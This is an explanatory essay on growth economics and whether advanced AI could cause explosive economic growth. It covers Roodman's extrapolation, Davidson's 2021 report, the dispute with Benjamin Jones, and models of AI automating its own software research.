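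Roodman illustrates the difference with an economy that has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6, or 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

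In this illustration, a unit of output spent on research always adds the same amount to technology, so φ is zero. To see how much harder ideas could become before growth stopped accelerating, take the fuller example in Roodman's technical paper:

output = A × capital^0.3 × population^0.3 × skills^0.3

Natural resources have the remaining weight of 0.1, and their quantity is fixed. The explosion condition from Aghion and colleagues, b ÷ (1 − a) > β, where β is 1 − φ, gives the threshold for φ. The difference is that population is now among the inputs that grow with output. Capital, population and skills have a combined weight of 0.9, which replaces a. Research is a fixed share of output, so b is 1. The left side is then 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and growth speeds up if 10 > 1 − φ, which means φ > −9. Above that threshold, steady output is unstable, and a small push sends it into growth or decline.

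Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 corresponds to a φ of −2.1, but they divided research spending by wages. In Roodman's model, research uses up output, so he divided the same spending by consumer prices instead. Measured this way, research effort rises faster for the same growth, and the estimates become 4.0 for β and about −3 for φ. This φ is still far above −9. A 1% rise in A makes ideas about 4% harder to find but eventually raises research spending by about 10%, so growth speeds up even though research productivity falls.

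Much of that margin comes from population. If population stops responding to output, the weights of the inputs that still respond add up to only 0.6. The 10 becomes 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and φ would have to exceed −1.5 for growth to explode. With φ at −3, growth in the same economy no longer explodes.

φ is much higher when estimated from the long historical record than from the past century. Roodman converts a B of 0.55 to a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, but with no clear trend over the longer run. That conclusion depends on counting ideas in absolute amounts. Bloom and colleagues use percentage terms, in which a φ of 0.2 is a β of 0.8, so ideas would have been getting harder to find all along, though much more slowly.

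### How far to trust the extrapolation

Roodman's early figures are estimates, since nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman took his figures for that period from the same 1978 atlas that Kremer had used. Garfinkel also found almost no archaeological evidence that long-run growth was accelerating before the industrial era. A single jump in the growth rate around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does, and it gives no reason to expect another jump.

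Garfinkel was mainly testing whether growth rose in proportion to output, which is a B of 1. A B of 0.55 is a weaker claim, though it also implies that output goes to infinity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, but that discarding them leaves the question open. He added that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post that draws on this debate, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

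Roodman tested the old data by scaling the uncertain figures all down or all up, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median explosion date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This is only partly reassuring, because shifting the ancient figures together largely preserves their pattern, which is what Garfinkel doubts.

Recent data, which are far better, raise a more serious problem for the date. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2021 that the model predicted 7% growth in 2020. World growth had recently averaged about 3.5%, and growth in the most advanced economies about 2%. The model bases its prediction on the size of the economy and doesn't separately account for how fast the economy has been growing. According to the model, much of the acceleration should already have happened.

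Davidson recalculated the median date at which growth reaches 30% a year, which was 2043 in the original model. Starting from 3.5% growth moved it to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to about 2110 or later. The shift is so large because, with B at 0.55, the formula for the years until infinity gives 26 years at 7% growth, 52 at 3.5% and 91 at 2%. Davidson did not claim that the adjusted versions were better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. But the forecast is weak evidence about when growth will accelerate, because correcting its starting point moves it by almost seventy years.

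The projected date of the explosion also moves later as new data arrive. With data through 2000, Roodman's median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. An alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, gave 2022, which has passed.

Roodman posted his technical paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, with its median of 2047 unchanged. Six months later, von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 arrived with world population a little above 8 billion. A population scientist interviewed by Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, said the exact day had been a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. His curve matched world population well for three decades and began to fail around 1993. By 2016 it implied about 17 billion people, while the actual population was 7.4 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end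 on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population on the curve would by then have been doubling every five years. People had become richer and chosen to have fewer children, which broke the link from output to population that both Kremer's explanation and Roodman's −9 depend on.

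## 2021: Davidson's report on AI and explosive growth

Roodman's colleague Ajeya Cotra was meanwhile forecasting when AI would transform the economy. Her draft forecast defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product (GWP) grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. She put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those probabilities would be far too high.

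Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examined whether economics gives such reasons. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, at which the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. He concluded that economics rules out neither explosive growth nor stagnation.

### From Roodman's model to Jones's

Davidson initially favoured Roodman's model because it draws on far more history than standard long-range forecasts and explains technological progress, which the exogenous growth models behind those forecasts don't.

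Davidson changed his mind because Jones's model can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. Most other endogenous growth models produce steady growth only if some parameter has an exact value. In Romer's model, φ must be exactly 1, because growth explodes if φ is higher and fades if it is lower. Jones's model requires only that the number of researchers grow steadily, as it roughly did in the twentieth century. Davidson thought there was about a 75% chance that models of this type explain recent growth. He also considered a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms spread research more thinly at just the rate that keeps growth steady. He doubted it, partly because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population.

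The version of Roodman's model with several inputs assumes that more output leads to more people. Davidson argues that this was true for most of history and then stopped being true:

1. Before about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. Growth accelerated.
2. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Higher output now made people richer without making them more numerous, which broke the loop.
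3. Since about 1900, growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset diminishing returns to research. Income per person in the richest countries has therefore grown at a steady 2% or so a year.
4. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and these would find more ideas. The loop would start again, and growth would accelerate.

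The evidence for the old loop is limited. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated for about 10,000 years, from tiny Flinders Island to Eurasia. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by population at the start. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120, but the regions also differed in many other ways, and Davidson left open whether another explanation might fit better.

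The acceleration might also have ended because returns to research began to diminish more steeply, in which case AI workers might not restart it. Davidson thinks this explanation is less likely. In the models he examined, growth accelerates even with φ at −2 if population responds to output, but stays steady even with φ at 0.5 if population grows at a fixed rate.

That last result comes from models without capital. When Davidson includes capital with a weight of 0.4, growth accelerates without help from population if φ is above −0.67. Roodman's long-run estimate of 0.2 is well above that, which implies that growth should have kept accelerating after 1880. Davidson infers that φ is lower in the modern economy, and Roodman's method gives −1.3 when the data start in 1000 CE. In a model with capital, the demographic transition ends the acceleration only if returns to research also diminish fairly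 steeply.

### Arguments that don't depend on the old loop

Davidson's second argument uses standard models of growth since 1900 and treats AI as capital. In a summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) illustrates the argument with laptops. Once there were ten billion new laptops, another billion would add little, because nobody would be left to use them. AI systems that could do whatever a person does with a laptop would remove that limit.

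In a model by Robin Hanson that Davidson cites, replacing all human labour with computers raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%. The model assumes computers' productivity doubles every two years. Bloom and colleagues showed that the chip industry kept up that pace only by adding researchers.

If AI did only part of the work, the 2017 chapter's condition for explosive growth would apply. With φ at −2, Davidson calculated that capital's share of both goods production and research would have to exceed 75%, compared with about 40% for the economy in recent data. He thought this unlikely within two decades but possible by 2100.

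His third argument is for people who distrust all these models. Growth rose from about 0.03% a year to 0.3% and then to 3%, and economists disagree about why. Someone who doesn't know what caused those increases has little basis for ruling out another. This argument supports keeping an open mind, but it doesn't explain what would cause another increase or when it would happen.

### Stagnation if AI does not replace researchers

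In Jones's model, growth slows gradually if the number of researchers stops increasing. For example, if β is 3 and A is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers becomes fixed, A's growth rate halves after about 33 years and falls to 0.25% after a century.

The United Nations expects population growth to slow greatly this century. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen, who used a semi-endogenous model and found that income per person would grow by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100, before counting the slowdown in population growth. In his summary, Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

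In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asked what happens if population falls. Keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two children per woman, and he cites fertility rates of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In his model, a shrinking population finds fewer and fewer new ideas, and living standards level off as the population approaches zero. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

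If population falls by 1% a year and λ is 1, all future generations together would do only as much research as today's population could do in 100 years. If A initially grows by 1% a year and β is 3, income per person would never rise more than about 60% above its present level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, the limit is about 90%. Even with Romer's equation, in which ideas don't get harder to find, the limit is 170%.

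AI that could replace researchers would remove this limit, because research effort would no longer depend on births. Davidson's forecasts for the century vary widely because the outcome depends mainly on whether such AI arrives.

### Davidson's probabilities and the survey of economists

In his conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He gets this figure by multiplying a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability above one-third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he gives his best guess as about 30%, and he writes that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

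Davidson gave Cotra's framework a weight of 70% in estimating when AI would arrive, although he favoured the low end of her range, so the estimate is not an independent check on her forecast. His analysis of growth supports the narrower conclusion that economics doesn't rule her forecast out.

Economists were far more sceptical. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed experts, whose central forecast was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%.

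Davidson points out that the participants rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. The organisers showed them growth data for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI, and didn't ask about outcomes with a probability below 10%. The survey also asked about average growth, which could be moderate even if growth became explosive late in the period. If growth were 2% until 2090 and 30% for the next ten years, the average from 2010 to 2100 would still be about 4.8%. Even so, the survey is evidence that economists who look at the past century see no sign of explosive growth.

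### The dispute with Benjamin Jones

Davidson published eight reviews of his report alongside it. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 chapter, praised the report's balance but considered 30% growth very unlikely.

Davidson and Jones first disagreed about precedent. Davidson had argued that growth has risen tenfold before, so it could again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was close to zero, growth has already risen by an almost unlimited multiple, which would make any future rate look possible. History does establish that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. At 30% a year, income would increase a thousandfold in about 26 years, while American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive.

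Davidson accepted part of this and put less weight on the ratio. But he noted that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. He added that much early progress had gone into supporting more people, so income per person understates that progress. Jones concluded that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. In his appendix, Davidson counts any period of such growth longer than ten years as explosive, so part of their disagreement was about duration.

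Their dispute about weak links depended on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones described how one farmer with a combine harvester gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a few per cent. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a higher elasticity, two-thirds, and found that output would quadruple.

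The same formula shows how long 30% growth could last under each assumption. It leaves out other sources of growth, as well as the people whom automation would free to work on the remaining tasks:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if AI does half of all tasks without limit | Years of 30% growth this allows | Share of tasks AI must do for ten such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (implied by Benjamin Jones's figure) | 1.5 times higher | 1.5 | 99% |
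| 0.5 | 2 times higher | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 4 times higher | 5.3 | 73% |

Even on Davidson's assumption, automating half of all tasks would not sustain 30% growth for a decade. He expected AI systems to move on to other things that people value, such as robots for physical work or research into much longer lives. Jones doubted that more machines would help with many of these tasks. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't make a journey faster. Faster journeys would require a new invention, and research has its own delays. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

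Jones also expected resistance from workers and owners whose skills and equipment would lose their value. Davidson replied that if a single region allowed full automation, its output would grow explosively, and other regions would copy it or shrink in comparison. This is a reason to expect resistance to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but a delay of some decades could move it past 2100. Davidson gave a roughly 25% chance that some unforeseen obstacle of this general kind would prevent explosive growth, and acknowledged having done very little research on the question.

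The national statistics showed no early signs of explosive growth either. William Nordhaus had run seven tests on American data up to 2014, looking for changes such as a rising capital share. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and two showed movement too slow to produce it before about 2100. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin before 2040, but not as a reason to doubt it later in the century.

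### Whether diminishing returns would stop an explosion

Davidson's reply to the objection about diminishing returns is strongest if AI can do every task. Machines could then build more machines, and research effort could grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if φ is −2.1.

The argument for explosive growth is weaker if AI automates only research. Aghion and colleagues showed that growth then slows in the long run when φ is below zero. Davidson answered that finding ways to automate tasks is itself research, so fully automated research might eventually automate the production of goods. This may be right, but it assumes that more research can automate the remaining tasks, which Benjamin Jones disputed.

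Davidson also observed that φ can be positive in the fields that matter most for building AI. It was 0.8 for computer chips in Bloom and colleagues' data, and about 0.85 for machine learning software in a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu. Progress in those fields could therefore accelerate even if it didn't in the economy as a whole.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but advised against high confidence. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how far physical bottlenecks would limit production, and how fast automation could proceed. The Foundation for American Innovation's critique, *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, considers both their review and Davidson's work useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

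### Jones's equation applied to AI software

From 2025, the debate turned increasingly to AI research itself. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

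growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ ÷ β is above one and slows down if it is below one. This condition doesn't depend on adding factories or chips, so software could improve very quickly before the rest of the economy changed much.

Existing estimates of the ratio fall both above and below 1. With λ at 1, Besiroglu's φ of 0.85 gives a ratio of nearly 7, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 55% as long as the one before. Erdil and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. At that ratio, again with λ at 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last.

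Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, argued with Daniel Eth in 2025 that λ ÷ β for AI software could well exceed one. Critics replied that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If experiments and thinking had equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas equation, and the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, the ratio would have to exceed two for progress to accelerate. If the two were complements, a fixed supply of computing power would eventually stop the acceleration at any ratio. Davidson answered that researchers could learn from smaller experiments, and that more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

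Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data from four leading AI companies. Researchers and computing power were close substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. The data therefore did not settle whether limits on computing power would stop the acceleration.

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work at the leading companies, but the evidence that it was speeding up AI progress was mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later its chief,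 Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Both statements could be true, because AI may have supplied some of the extra research effort needed to keep progress steady, without speeding it up. The effect may also have grown between the period Google DeepMind measured and the interview.
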